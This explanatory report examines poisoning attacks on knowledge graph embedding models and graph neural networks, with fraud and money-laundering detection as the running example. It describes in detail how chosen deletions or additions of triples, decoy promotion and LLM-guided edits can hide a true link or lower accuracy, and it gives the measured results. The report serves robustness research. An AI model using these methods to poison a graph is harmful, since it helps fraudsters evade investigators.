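# Whether machine-learning predictions on knowledge graphs can be trusted when adversaries control part of the data

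## How models predict from a graph, and what an attacker can change

A knowledge graph is a set of facts stored as typed links between entities such as people, places, companies or bank accounts. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Sam, holds, account 1). *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) reports that Freebase, a public graph of general knowledge, had around 1.2 billion triples and more than 80 million entities. Even graphs of that size have gaps, so developers train machine-learning models to predict the missing facts. Related models label entities (for example, accounts as fraudulent or legitimate), recommend products and answer questions.

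Large knowledge graphs often grow automatically from user content or the web, as Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*. Some of the people who supply that content may gain from a wrong prediction. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a small fraud investigation. Their graph contains people and bank accounts but lacks the triple (Sam, allied_with, Joe), which an investigator would like to have. A model trained on the intact graph predicts that this triple is true. After an attacker deletes or adds one triple, a model trained on the altered graph predicts that (Sam, allied_with, Joe) is false.

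For example, suppose the graph lists Sam and Joe as holders of the same account, and many other pairs who share an account are known allies. The shared account then counts as evidence that Sam and Joe are allies, even though nobody wrote a rule for this. An attacker can weaken that evidence by removing the record of the shared account or adding misleading records about Sam. The attacker doesn't need to change the triple (Sam, allied_with, Joe), which was not in the graph.

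### Scoring a missing triple

A knowledge graph embedding (KGE) model gives each entity and each relation a vector, a list of perhaps 50 or 100 numbers, and computes a score for any triple from its three vectors. The models differ mainly in how they combine the vectors. TransE, the model that Bordes and colleagues introduced, treats a relation as a step from one point to another. If the triple is true, the head vector h plus the relation vector r should land close to the tail vector t, so the score is minus the length of the miss:

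TransE score = −‖h + r − t‖

Suppose each vector has two numbers, with Sam at (1, 0), allied_with at (−1, 1) and Joe at (0, 1). Sam plus allied_with equals Joe's vector, so (Sam, allied_with, Joe) scores 0, the highest possible score. For a stranger, Ann, at (−1, 0), the sum differs from Ann's vector by (1, 1), which has a length of about 1.41, so (Sam, allied_with, Ann) scores about −1.41.

DistMult, which Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014) tested in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiplies instead. It takes the first number of each of the three vectors and multiplies them together, does the same with the second numbers and so on, and adds up the products:

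DistMult score = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₖrₖtₖ

If Sam is (0.6, 0.8), the relation is (1, 0.5) and Joe is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.48 + 0.24 = 0.72. Swapping head and tail does not change the score. This is harmless for an alliance, which runs both ways, but DistMult also gives "Sam holds the account" and "the account holds Sam" the same score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

All these vectors start out random, and training has to move them to useful places. The difficulty is that a knowledge graph contains only facts that someone recorded as true, while a model also needs examples of falsehood. Developers therefore manufacture them. They take a true triple and replace its head or its tail with a random entity, so that (Sam, holds, account 1) might become (Sam, holds, account 7). Nobody checks that the result is in fact false; with thousands of entities to draw from, it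 usually is. Training then pushes each true triple to a better score than its corrupted copy. For TransE the penalty on each such pair is

max(0, γ + d(true) − d(corrupted))

where d is the length of the miss and γ is a margin that the developer picks. With a margin of 1, a true triple that misses by 0.4 and a corrupted one that misses by 0.9 incur a penalty of 0.5. Small adjustments to the vectors continue until the corrupted triple misses by at least 1 more than the true one. Bordes and colleagues also hold every entity vector at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty simply by stretching the vectors.

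An attacker can exploit two features of this procedure. The penalty treats every recorded triple as true, whether a bank's compliance officer entered it or Sam did. Each entity also has a single vector that is used in all of its triples. A false triple about Sam therefore changes Sam's vector, which shifts the score of every other triple in which Sam appears, including the missing one that the investigator cares about.

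A score means little on its own, so link prediction compares the scores of different candidates. To test a model, developers hold back some true triples, replace the tail of each with every entity in the graph in turn, and rank the results by score. They then do the same with the head. Bordes and colleagues also remove any candidate that forms another known fact, so that a model isn't penalized for ranking one correct answer above another.

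The usual summary of these ranks is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of each correct answer. If three correct answers come 1st, 2nd and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.533. A perfect model gets 1. Changes at the top of the list affect the MRR far more than changes further down. A fall from 1st to 2nd place lowers an answer's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a fall from 10th to 100th lowers it by only 0.09. On FB15k, a subset of Freebase with 14,951 entities, Yang and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.35 for DistMult and 0.32 for TransE. Newer models do better, but DistMult and TransE remain standard targets in research on attacks.

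### Passing messages between neighbours

A KGE model of this sort stores a vector for each entity. A graph neural network (GNN) instead computes the vector from the features of the entity and its neighbours. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) showed that at least eight earlier models were versions of one procedure, which it called message passing. In each round, each node receives a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up and uses the total to update its own vector.

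Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, adapted the procedure to graphs with typed links. If xᵥ is the current vector of node v, its next vector is

x′ᵥ = σ( W₀xᵥ + Σᵣ Σᵤ Wᵣxᵤ / cᵥᵣ )

Here u runs over the neighbours that relation r connects to v, and cᵥᵣ is commonly the number of those neighbours, so the inner sum is an average. Each relation has its own matrix of learned weights Wᵣ, so "shares an address with" can count differently from "paid". W₀ carries over the node's own vector, and σ is a non-linear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. After the last round, a final layer can turn an account's vector into a label such as "fraudulent". The vectors can also be used in a scoring function such as DistMult. Schlichtkrull and colleagues reported that adding their network improved on DistMult alone by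 29.8% on FB15k-237, a cleaned-up version of FB15k.

Because the formula averages over neighbours, a false link generally has more influence on a node with few connections. A new payment partner supplies half of an account's payment term in the next round if the account had one partner before, but only a hundredth if it had 99. How far the prediction moves also depends on the learned weights. After two rounds, a node's vector reflects its neighbours' neighbours, so an attacker can influence an account without linking to it.

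### Describing an attacker

Calling a model robust makes little sense without saying which attacker it is robust against. Researchers describe an attacker by what they can write, when they write it, what they know, how many edits they can make and what they want.

What an attacker can change in the graph depends on their access. A bank employee, or an intruder with an employee's password, might delete or rewrite existing triples. An ordinary customer can't do that, but can open accounts and make payments. Work on GNNs makes the same distinction between graph modification and graph injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes and links without changing existing ones. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that modification is of limited practical use because it requires permission to change existing elements and can easily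 trigger alarms. This argument favors the paper's own injection attack, and how often alarms go off will vary between systems, but the point about permission is hard to dispute. Some attackers don't change the graph. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) studies attacks on systems that answer questions from a graph, in which the attacker changes the question.

A poisoning attack changes the data before a model trains on it, while an evasion attack changes the input of a model that has already been trained. The two kinds of model differ in their exposure to these attacks. A false triple can't affect TransE or DistMult until someone retrains the model, because its stored vectors don't change before then. A GNN in a live payment system may compute an account's vector from its current links, in which case a new payment can change a prediction the same day, without retraining.

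A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals, while a black-box attacker cannot. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the model's design and can read its learned vectors but can alter only the training data. Definitions of the black-box case vary. In *JANUS* (2025), which presents an injection attack on GNNs, the black-box attacker usually has to rely on the answers to queries. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) adds a grey-box attacker, who has the training data and labels but not the model. This attacker can train a surrogate, a stand-in for the real model, and use it to plan the attack.

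Keeping a KGE model secret may slow an attacker down, but the evidence suggests that a company can't rely on secrecy for protection. *LLMAtKGE* (2025) uses a language model to choose which triples to add or delete, without access to the attacked model's internals. Across four KGE models and two standard datasets, its reported results in many cases approach or surpass those of white-box attacks.

The budget is the number or share of edits the attacker may make. *AuditVotes* (2025), a paper on defences with provable guarantees, counts added and deleted links separately, while other work sets one limit for all edits. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow a single edit, which must involve the head or tail of the target triple. FB15k-237 has 272,115 training triples, so one edit is less than 0.0004% of the data, whereas a budget of 1% allows about 2,700 edits. Results at these two scales measure quite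 different things, so readers need to know the budget to interpret the damage.

A budget also leaves out most of the real-world effort an attack takes. A new bank account, which requires identity papers, counts the same as a new line in a public database that anyone can edit. The budget doesn't include the work of finding a good edit either. FB15k-237 has 14,541 entities and 237 relations, which makes about 50 billion possible triples, far too many to test by retraining a model for each one. Attackers therefore need shortcuts, and an attack's success depends heavily on how good its shortcut is.

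Finally, attacks differ in their goals. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy, which a vandal or a competitor might want. A targeted attack is meant to change chosen predictions. Sam, for example, wants one link to disappear and doesn't care what the model predicts about anyone else. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* focuses on targeted attacks, partly because they are often harder to detect in real systems.

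### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a model reliable under attack may mean different things. Some mean that average accuracy holds up, so the MRR or the share of correct labels stays close to what it was after someone corrupts part of the graph. This is a sensible standard for a search engine, where a few more bad results among millions do limited harm. Others mean that a chosen prediction holds up even when attackers concentrate all their changes on it. An investigator who is about to act on the link between Sam and Joe needs this second kind of reliability, because a model can keep nearly all of its average accuracy and still get the targeted triple wrong.

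The strongest claim about a prediction's robustness is that no attack within a stated budget can change it, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A proof of this claim is called a robustness certificate. Because a wrong prediction can also be certified, *AuditVotes* reports certified accuracy, the share of nodes that are both classified correctly and certified, alongside clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on an unaltered graph.

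Ordinary test accuracy supports none of these claims. Bordes and colleagues split the triples of FB15k at random into training and test sets, which is a reasonable test of whether a model can fill gaps that arose by chance, but not of how it handles edits chosen by an attacker. Averaging over the test set also hides individual failures almost completely. FB15k-237 has 20,466 test triples, and moving one of them from first place to last would lower the MRR by less than 0.00005. If the attacker added false triples before the split, some of them will land in the test set as correct answers, and the model's score will rise when it reproduces them.

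Test scores can mislead even when nobody is attacking. Schlichtkrull and colleagues recount a flaw that Toutanova and Chen found in FB15k in 2015. Many test triples were reversed training triples, so a model could get them right largely by memorising. A simple classifier that used this pattern beat the existing systems by a wide margin, and the discovery led to the creation of FB15k-237. In the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) judges that the gap between benchmark and deployed performance is widest where the stakes are highest, and names fraud as an example. This is one researcher's qualitative assessment, but it fits with how the benchmarks are built.

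Learning how a model behaves under attack requires attacking it. This report starts with the smallest case, a few edits aimed at one prediction of a KGE model, and then covers corruption spread across a larger part of the graph. Next it covers fraud detectors, recommenders and question-answering systems, which each face a different kind of attacker. Defences come after the attacks because a defence has to work against attackers who know how it works. Proofs come last, for cases where surviving every known attack is not enough.

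## Testing whether a few edits can change one chosen prediction

An attacker can change one prediction of a knowledge graph embedding (KGE) model only by changing its training data. Bhardwaj (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, gives the example of a financial regulator who uses such a model to look for money laundering. The launderers supply some of the data, including their personal details and transactions, and have a strong motive to escape detection.

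Researchers usually test this kind of attack by training a model on the intact graph and choosing some target triples. They then edit the graph, train a new model with the same settings and compare the targets' ranks between the two models. Retraining the model for every candidate edit isn't feasible, so attacks use shortcuts to choose edits, and they differ mainly in which shortcut they use.

### Pushing one vector in a chosen direction

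Two groups published attacks on link prediction in 2019, and each described its work as the first of its kind. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, set out to lower the score f(h, r, t) of a target triple with a fixed number of edits. They leave the relation's vector alone because it is hard to move. Freebase has only 1,345 relation types for tens of millions of entities, so a typical relation appears in far more triples than a typical entity does, and a few edits make little difference to it. The attack moves an entity instead, for example the head. The desired shift is

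shift = −(step size) × (gradient of f with respect to h)

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to h raises the score fastest, so the minus sign gives the direction that lowers it fastest.

Suppose the model is TransE and each vector has two numbers, with h = (0, 0), r = (1, 0) and t = (1, 0.5). Head plus relation is (1, 0), which is 0.5 below the tail, so the target scores −0.5. Moving the head straight down increases this distance fastest. With a step of 1, the desired shift is (0, −1), which would put head plus relation at (1, −1) and lower the target's score to −1.5.

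The attacker can't write this new vector into the model, so they need training triples that will push the head towards it. A good triple to add is one that would fit the head well in its new position but fits it badly now, because training will move the head to reduce the misfit. For a candidate with relation r′ and tail t′, Zhang and colleagues calculate

adding score = λ₂ f(h + shift, r′, t′) − λ₃ f(h, r′, t′)

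where λ₂ and λ₃ are weights that the attacker chooses. Set both to 1 and take a candidate with relation (0, 1) and tail (0, 0). If the head were at (0, −1), this triple would fit perfectly and score 0. With the head at (0, 0), it misses by 1 and scores −1. Its adding score is 0 − (−1) = +1, so it is worth adding. A candidate with the same relation but tail (0, 1) already fits the head where it is, and would miss by 1 after the shift. Its adding score is −1 − 0 = −1. Adding it would help to hold the head in place.

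For deletions the reasoning runs the other way:

deleting score = f(h, r′, t′) − λ₁ f(h + shift, r′, t′)

With all the weights at 1, this is the adding score with its sign reversed. If the triple with tail (0, 1) were already in the graph, it would score +1 as a deletion, because removing it would let the head move. The attacker scores every triple that could be deleted, or a random sample of the triples that could be added, and makes the edits with the highest scores.

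These scores are only a rough forecast. Training also moves the vectors of the new triple's relation and tail, which can reduce the misfit without moving the head's vector far. The head's other triples also limit how far it moves, so the same edit should move a head with 100 triples less than one with three.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 random test triples from each of two graphs, FB15k and WN18, the latter a graph of word meanings from WordNet. Deletions worked best. On WN18, deleting one chosen triple per target cut the targets' MRR from 0.39 to 0.11 for TransE and from 0.41 to 0.02 for RESCAL, a forerunner of DistMult that gives each relation a full matrix. Random deletions only lowered the MRR to 0.36 for TransE and 0.40 for RESCAL. The chosen deletions also cut the share of targets that TransE placed in its top ten from 70% to 26%, which would matter to an investigator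 who reads only the first ten names. On FB15k, where each entity appears in many more triples, four deletions per target lowered TransE's MRR only from 0.26 to 0.19.

WN18 is also unusually easy to attack. Many of its facts appear again under an inverse relation, so deleting that one copy can probably remove most of the evidence for a target.

Additions did less damage than deletions. Six chosen additions per target lowered TransE's score on WN18 from 0.39 to 0.21, but random additions also lowered it to 0.30. On FB15k, eight chosen additions per target left TransE at 0.24, the same score as with random additions. The attacks needed little computing power. On a laptop, choosing the deletions for one target took 0.13 seconds, and choosing the additions took 3.36 seconds.

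### Reaching the target through its neighbours

An investigator who doubts a prediction about Sam will probably check Sam's records first. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed an indirect attack, which edits triples about another entity, the proxy, and leaves the records of the target's head and tail unchanged. If the proxy's vector moves, training adjusts its neighbours' vectors, and the change can spread along a chain of links to the head.

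The attacker plans this chain backwards from the head. Suppose relation r₁ links the head to a neighbour with vector n. Among all shifts of a fixed length, the attacker looks for the neighbour's shift that maximises

f(h + shift, r₁, n + neighbour's shift) − f(h, r₁, n + neighbour's shift)

In words, once the neighbour has moved, the link should fit the head's new position better than its old one. In the TransE example, if the link already fits perfectly, the neighbour should make the same move as the head, (0, −1), so that the link still fits. The attacker repeats this calculation for the neighbour's neighbour and so on out to the proxy, then ranks edits to the proxy with the earlier scores for adding and deleting.

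Much of the push is lost along the path because each entity's other triples limit how far it moves. Zhang and colleagues account for this by subtracting a penalty that grows with both the average and the largest number of triples per entity on the path. The best path to Sam therefore runs through entities with few triples, such as a little-used account.

The indirect attack needed many more edits and achieved less. On FB15k, 60 additions per target lowered TransE's MRR from 0.26 to 0.23. On WN18, five deletions per target lowered it from 0.39 to 0.35, but random indirect deletions raised it to 0.44. Random deletions shouldn't help a model, so retraining alone can probably shift the MRR of 100 targets by about 0.05, more than the attack lowered it on either dataset.

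It is also uncertain whether the attack is harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues argue that the number of triples a defender must check grows exponentially with distance from the target. This is plausible, but the proxies in their experiments were only one link away, and they didn't run a detector. Sixty edits also give a defender more to find than eight, which could help one who filters suspect triples.

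### Estimating the effect of retraining

The adding score favours triples that push in the right direction, but doesn't estimate how far the vector will move. The other attack from 2019, CRIAGE, does. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, allow one edit per target and require the edited triple to have the same tail as the target. They then assume that the edit changes only the tail's vector, since its effects on the target's head and relation are much smaller. For an added triple, the estimated change in the target's score is

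z · (1 − φ) (H + φ(1 − φ) z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹ z′

Here z combines the target's head and relation into one vector (in DistMult, by multiplying their vectors element by element), and z′ does the same for the added triple. φ is the probability that the model already gives the added triple. If φ is close to 1, adding the triple has little effect because the model already predicts it. H is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how strongly the existing triples constrain the tail's vector.

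For example, suppose each vector is a single number, with z = 1, z′ = −1 and φ = 0.1. If H is 2, the target's score falls by 0.9 / 2.09, or about 0.43. If H is 20, as it might be for a tail with many more triples, the score falls by only about 0.04.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining on two graphs, of 14 and 104 entities. The estimated ranking of possible additions had correlations of 0.95 and 0.99 with the true ranking. They had to use small graphs because the comparison requires retraining the model for every candidate addition, so the accuracy of the estimates on large graphs is less certain.

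Large graphs also have too many possible additions to score one by one. YAGO3-10, a general-knowledge graph with 123,170 entities, has about 4.5 million per target. CRIAGE avoids this search by calculating the ideal z′ and then using a small neural network to translate it back into a head and a relation. In tests, the network recovered the correct pair 90% to 98% of the time.

When all the test triples were targets, CRIAGE cut DistMult's MRR on YAGO3-10 from 0.46 to 0.37, while random additions cut it to 0.44. CRIAGE also cut the MRR of ConvE, which passes the head and relation through a convolutional neural network, from 0.50 to 0.42. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then tested the attack on the 100 triples that each model had ranked first by the narrowest margin. The MRR on these triples fell from 1.00 to 0.66 for DistMult and 0.68 for ConvE, while random additions lowered it to about 0.9. These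 triples are the easiest targets, so the results show how the attack affects borderline predictions rather than typical ones.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tried raising the score of the false triple that the model ranked just behind the target. In seven of eight comparisons, this lowered the target's MRR more than attacking the target's own score did. They attribute this to the lack of evidence about the false triple in the graph, which makes its score easier to change.

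### Tracing a prediction to one triple

The single-edit attacks of Bhardwaj and colleagues work on all kinds of KGE model. They use instance attribution methods, which researchers developed to explain predictions by looking for the training examples that most influenced them. If one triple is largely responsible for the prediction that Sam and Joe are allies, that triple is the obvious one for an attacker to delete.

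The most elaborate of these methods, influence functions, estimates how removing a triple would change all of the model's vectors. The simplest only compares two triples. For DistMult, the attacker lists the products that the model would normally add up for each triple, which were (0.48, 0.24) for Sam, allied_with and Joe in the earlier example. They then delete the neighbouring triple whose list points in the direction most similar to the target triple's. To add a triple instead, they copy the most influential triple but replace one of its entities with the entity whose vector is least similar.

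Bhardwaj and colleagues tested seven measures of influence on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, a version of WN18 without the inverse relations. They attacked TransE, DistMult, ConvE and ComplEx, a variant of DistMult that uses complex numbers so that direction matters. For each model they took 100 test triples that it had ranked first, so every MRR started at 1.00. The table gives the MRR after one edit per target, chosen with the best measure in each case.

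| Graph and model | Random deletion anywhere | Random deletion near target | Chosen deletion | Random addition near target | Chosen addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
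| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

On WN18RR, one well-chosen deletion is often enough to ruin the targeted prediction. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to the graph's sparseness. Each target has few neighbours, so the model may rely on only one or two of them.

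On FB15k-237, the MRR fell by 37% to 47%, but most of this fall also occurred when the deletions were random and could be anywhere in the graph. 100 random deletions among 272,115 triples seem too few to do so much harm. More likely, retraining reshuffles the top ranks anyway, and a target that starts in first place can only go down. Chosen deletions lowered the MRR by 0.08 to 0.10 more than random deletions near the target, and chosen additions lowered it by 0.03 to 0.06 more than random additions near the target.

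For deletions, comparing directions required less computation than influence functions and worked at least as well in every case except ConvE on WN18RR, where it did no better than a random deletion near the target. An attacker with modest computing resources can therefore do nearly as much harm as one who can run influence functions.

The older attacks generally did less well in this test. With one edit each, the deletions of Zhang and colleagues lowered TransE to 0.54 on WN18RR, slightly lower than any of the new methods did, but left DistMult at 0.88, no lower than random deletion did. Their additions had about the same effect as random ones. CRIAGE's deletions lowered DistMult to 0.73, but its code failed on ConvE because it needed to invert a matrix that had no inverse. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote their own version of Zhang's attack and gave it a smaller budget than in the original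 FB15k experiments, so this comparison doesn't refute the earlier results.

### Promoting a rival answer

A target prediction also drops in rank if another candidate overtakes it. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) based an attack on this in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*. In their example, a model correctly predicts that Karl is affiliated with Joe, a mobster. The attacker adds triples that make the model rank Bob, who is not under suspicion, above Joe.

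The triple (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob) is the decoy. Adding it directly wouldn't work, because the ranking leaves out facts that are already in the graph. The attacker instead adds other triples from which the model will infer the decoy, using one of three patterns:

- Symmetry: if Bob is affiliated with Karl, then Karl is affiliated with Bob.
- Inversion: if an account is owned by Karl, then Karl owns the account.
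- Composition: two links in a row imply a third, as when a person's account receives money from a company and this suggests a tie between the person and the company.

The attacker can find suitable relations from the model's vectors. In TransE, the vectors of two inverse relations add up to roughly zero because each undoes the other. If two relations in a row imply a third, their vectors add up to roughly the third's vector.

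Exploiting symmetry works especially well against DistMult, which gives a triple and its reverse the same score. When the attacker adds (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl), the model learns to give a high score to the decoy, (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob), as well. The decoy stays in the ranking because it isn't in the graph.

For each model, the targets were all the test triples it had ranked in its top ten. The table shows the lowest MRR that Bhardwaj and colleagues obtained with each pattern.

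| Graph and model | Before | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
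| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Symmetry worked best in every case. On FB15k-237, the other two patterns did about as well as random edits. Inversion was limited because neither graph contains inverse relations. On the original WN18, which does contain them, inversion was the most effective attack against ComplEx.

Composition attacks backfired on TransE, raising the targets' MRR on WN18RR from 0.36 to at least 0.53, which would have helped the investigator. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that TransE learned a pattern from the added triples that improved its predictions in general, including those for the targets. An attacker who can't retrain the model to check the result runs a real risk of the same outcome.

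These attacks also changed more of the graph than the previous ones. The symmetry attack adds two triples per target, one for a rival head and one for a rival tail, and the composition attack adds four. With 1,315 targets for DistMult on WN18RR, the symmetry attack could add as many as 2,630 triples together, or 3% of the training data. Some of the damage to a given target may come from edits meant for other targets, so an attacker with a single target might achieve less than the results in the table.

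### What these tests assume

All the attacks so far require full access to the model, including its learned vectors, and few real attackers have such access. Bhardwaj defends the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from computer security, that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret. On this view, testing against an attacker who knows everything gives the worst case.

Even an attacker who knows everything may choose edits badly, because all of these methods use shortcuts. The repeated tests show that a shortcut that works on TransE can fail on DistMult. If a model withstands one of these attacks, a better one might still succeed.

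The fraudster wants to change a correct prediction that the model ranks highly, so it is reasonable to attack only such predictions. But selecting them makes the MRR fall even when the edits are random, as happened on FB15k-237. The fair baseline is therefore a model retrained after random edits, rather than the original model. Results also aren't comparable between tests that choose targets ranked first, targets ranked in the top ten, or targets at random.

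The number of edits allowed also varies, from one per target to 60. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) makes a similar complaint about methods that explain predictions by listing influential triples, noting that studies tend to compare how effective the lists are and overlook how long they are.

The tests mostly measure whether an attacker can hide a true fact. Someone who wants to frame Sam needs instead to make a chosen false fact look true. The formulas of Zhang and colleagues and of CRIAGE can do this with their signs reversed, and the decoy attacks show that raising a false triple is possible. But the MRR of the targets doesn't show how often a particular false triple would reach first place.

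The attackers in these tests use only entities already in the graph. Bhardwaj considers adding entities unrealistic because KGE models can make predictions only about entities they saw in training. That reasoning applies to an account opened after training, but a launderer could open one well before the next training run, and the tests don't cover that case.

### Attacking without access to the model

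An attacker who can't inspect a model can still study the data it was trained on. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, use a program that learns logical rules from the graph. For a given target prediction, they look for the rule with the highest confidence that would explain it, then delete or alter one of the triples the rule depends on.

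For example, one rule is that if A is married to C and C has a child B, then B is also A's child. Suppose the model predicts that Anna has a child called Ben, and the graph lists Anna as married to Carl and Carl as Ben's father. If the attacker deletes the triple about Carl and Ben, the rule no longer supports the prediction. The attacker can plan this without seeing the model's vectors or knowing which model the defender uses.

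A KGE model has no explicit rules, so it isn't obvious that this should work. Betz and colleagues call their result surprising and conclude that rules can partly explain what embedding models do. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had already found signs of this when they used CRIAGE to identify the most influential triples for DistMult and ConvE on YAGO3-10. The triples often fitted short rules, including the one about married parents.

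*LLMAtKGE* replaces the rule learner with a language model, Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. The attack presents the choice of edit as a multiple-choice question. For a deletion, a filter picks out the neighbouring triples closest in meaning to the target, and the model chooses one. For an addition, the model chooses a replacement entity from well-connected entities two or three links from the target. The model also writes an explanation of each choice.

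*LLMAtKGE* compares these attacks on targets that all four KGE models had ranked first. The table gives the MRR after one deletion per target. PLM-Attack is an earlier black-box attack that also uses a language model.

| Attack | Access to model | WN18RR: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE | FB15k-237: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
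| Zhang and colleagues | Full | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Influence functions | Full | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Betz and colleagues | No | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| PLM-Attack | No | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| *LLMAtKGE* | No | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

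On WN18RR, attacks without access to the model are as strong as those with full access, and often stronger. The language-model attack did the most damage to DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, while the rule-based attack did the most damage to TransE. On FB15k-237, the results are close, and the language model's deletions against DistMult were barely more effective than random deletions. An attacker who knows the model's vectors is evidently not the worst case for a defender, at least with the attacks researchers have found so far.

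The table probably overstates somewhat how well black-box attacks compare with the others. Influence functions left ConvE on WN18RR at 0.86 here, but took it to 0.22 in the original experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues. The targets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the rerun may not have worked properly. *LLMAtKGE* also omits the simple comparison of directions, which took DistMult to 0.25 in the original test. On balance, the evidence suggests that attackers without access to the model do about as well as those with it, not better.

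Additions remain much weaker than deletions, whichever method chooses them. On WN18RR, the rule-based attack lowered DistMult's score to 0.86 and ComplEx's to 0.82, compared with 0.97 for random additions. It did more damage there than the language model's attack, which lowered the scores to 0.92 and 0.91. On FB15k-237, nearly every attack ended within about 0.05 of random additions. The main exception was the language model's attack on TransE, which lowered the score to 0.65, compared with 0.74 for random additions. The weakness of additions matters because they are usually the only edits an ordinary customer can make.

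Much of the language model's success with deletions comes from WN18RR itself. In one example, the target is that "feverish" is a derivationally related form of "pyrexia", and the language model deletes the same fact written the other way round. Removing the inverse relations from WN18 left these mirrored facts in place because the relation is the same in both directions. They make the target easy for the KGE models to predict and give the attacker an obvious triple to delete. *LLMAtKGE* also acknowledges that the language model had probably learned much of WordNet's content during training. It would not have that advantage with a bank's account records.

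Even the black-box attackers in these tests can read the graph. The attack by Betz and colleagues learns its rules from the training data, and the language model has to see the triples around the target. Anyone can download a public graph, but a bank's customer sees only their own records and would have to guess what other evidence connects Sam to Joe.

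## Testing how far accuracy falls when part of the graph is corrupted

A single edit can ruin one chosen prediction, but lowering a model's overall accuracy takes many more edits. The threat therefore depends partly on how easily false facts get into a graph and how long they stay there.

### False facts in Wikidata

Wikidata is a public knowledge graph that anyone can edit, even without registering, and its software accepts any edit that has the right format. In *Vandalism Detection in Crowdsourced Knowledge Bases*, Heindorf (2019) describes edits that changed Barack Obama's type from "human" to "extraterrestrial life" and his spouse to Peter Piper. Vandalism in knowledge bases can spread to other products, and has led Apple's Siri to call Angela Merkel a pig and Yahoo to describe Obama as the founder of ISIS.

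Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases*, estimated how common vandalism is from the 24 million edits that people had made by hand up to November 2014. Administrators and other trusted users had reversed 103,205 of these edits with a tool meant for vandalism and test edits, and another 64,820 had been reversed with tools open to everyone. A reviewer checked 1,000 edits from each group and judged 86% of the first and 62% of the second to be vandalism, which suggests that the community caught about 129,000 cases.

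The community probably missed more vandalism than it caught. The reviewer also checked 1,000 edits that nobody had reversed with these tools and found that 11 were vandalism. At that rate, the remaining edits would contain about 260,000 more cases, and the community would have caught only a third of all vandalism. Because this estimate is based on 11 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Editors may also have manually corrected some of the cases counted as missed.

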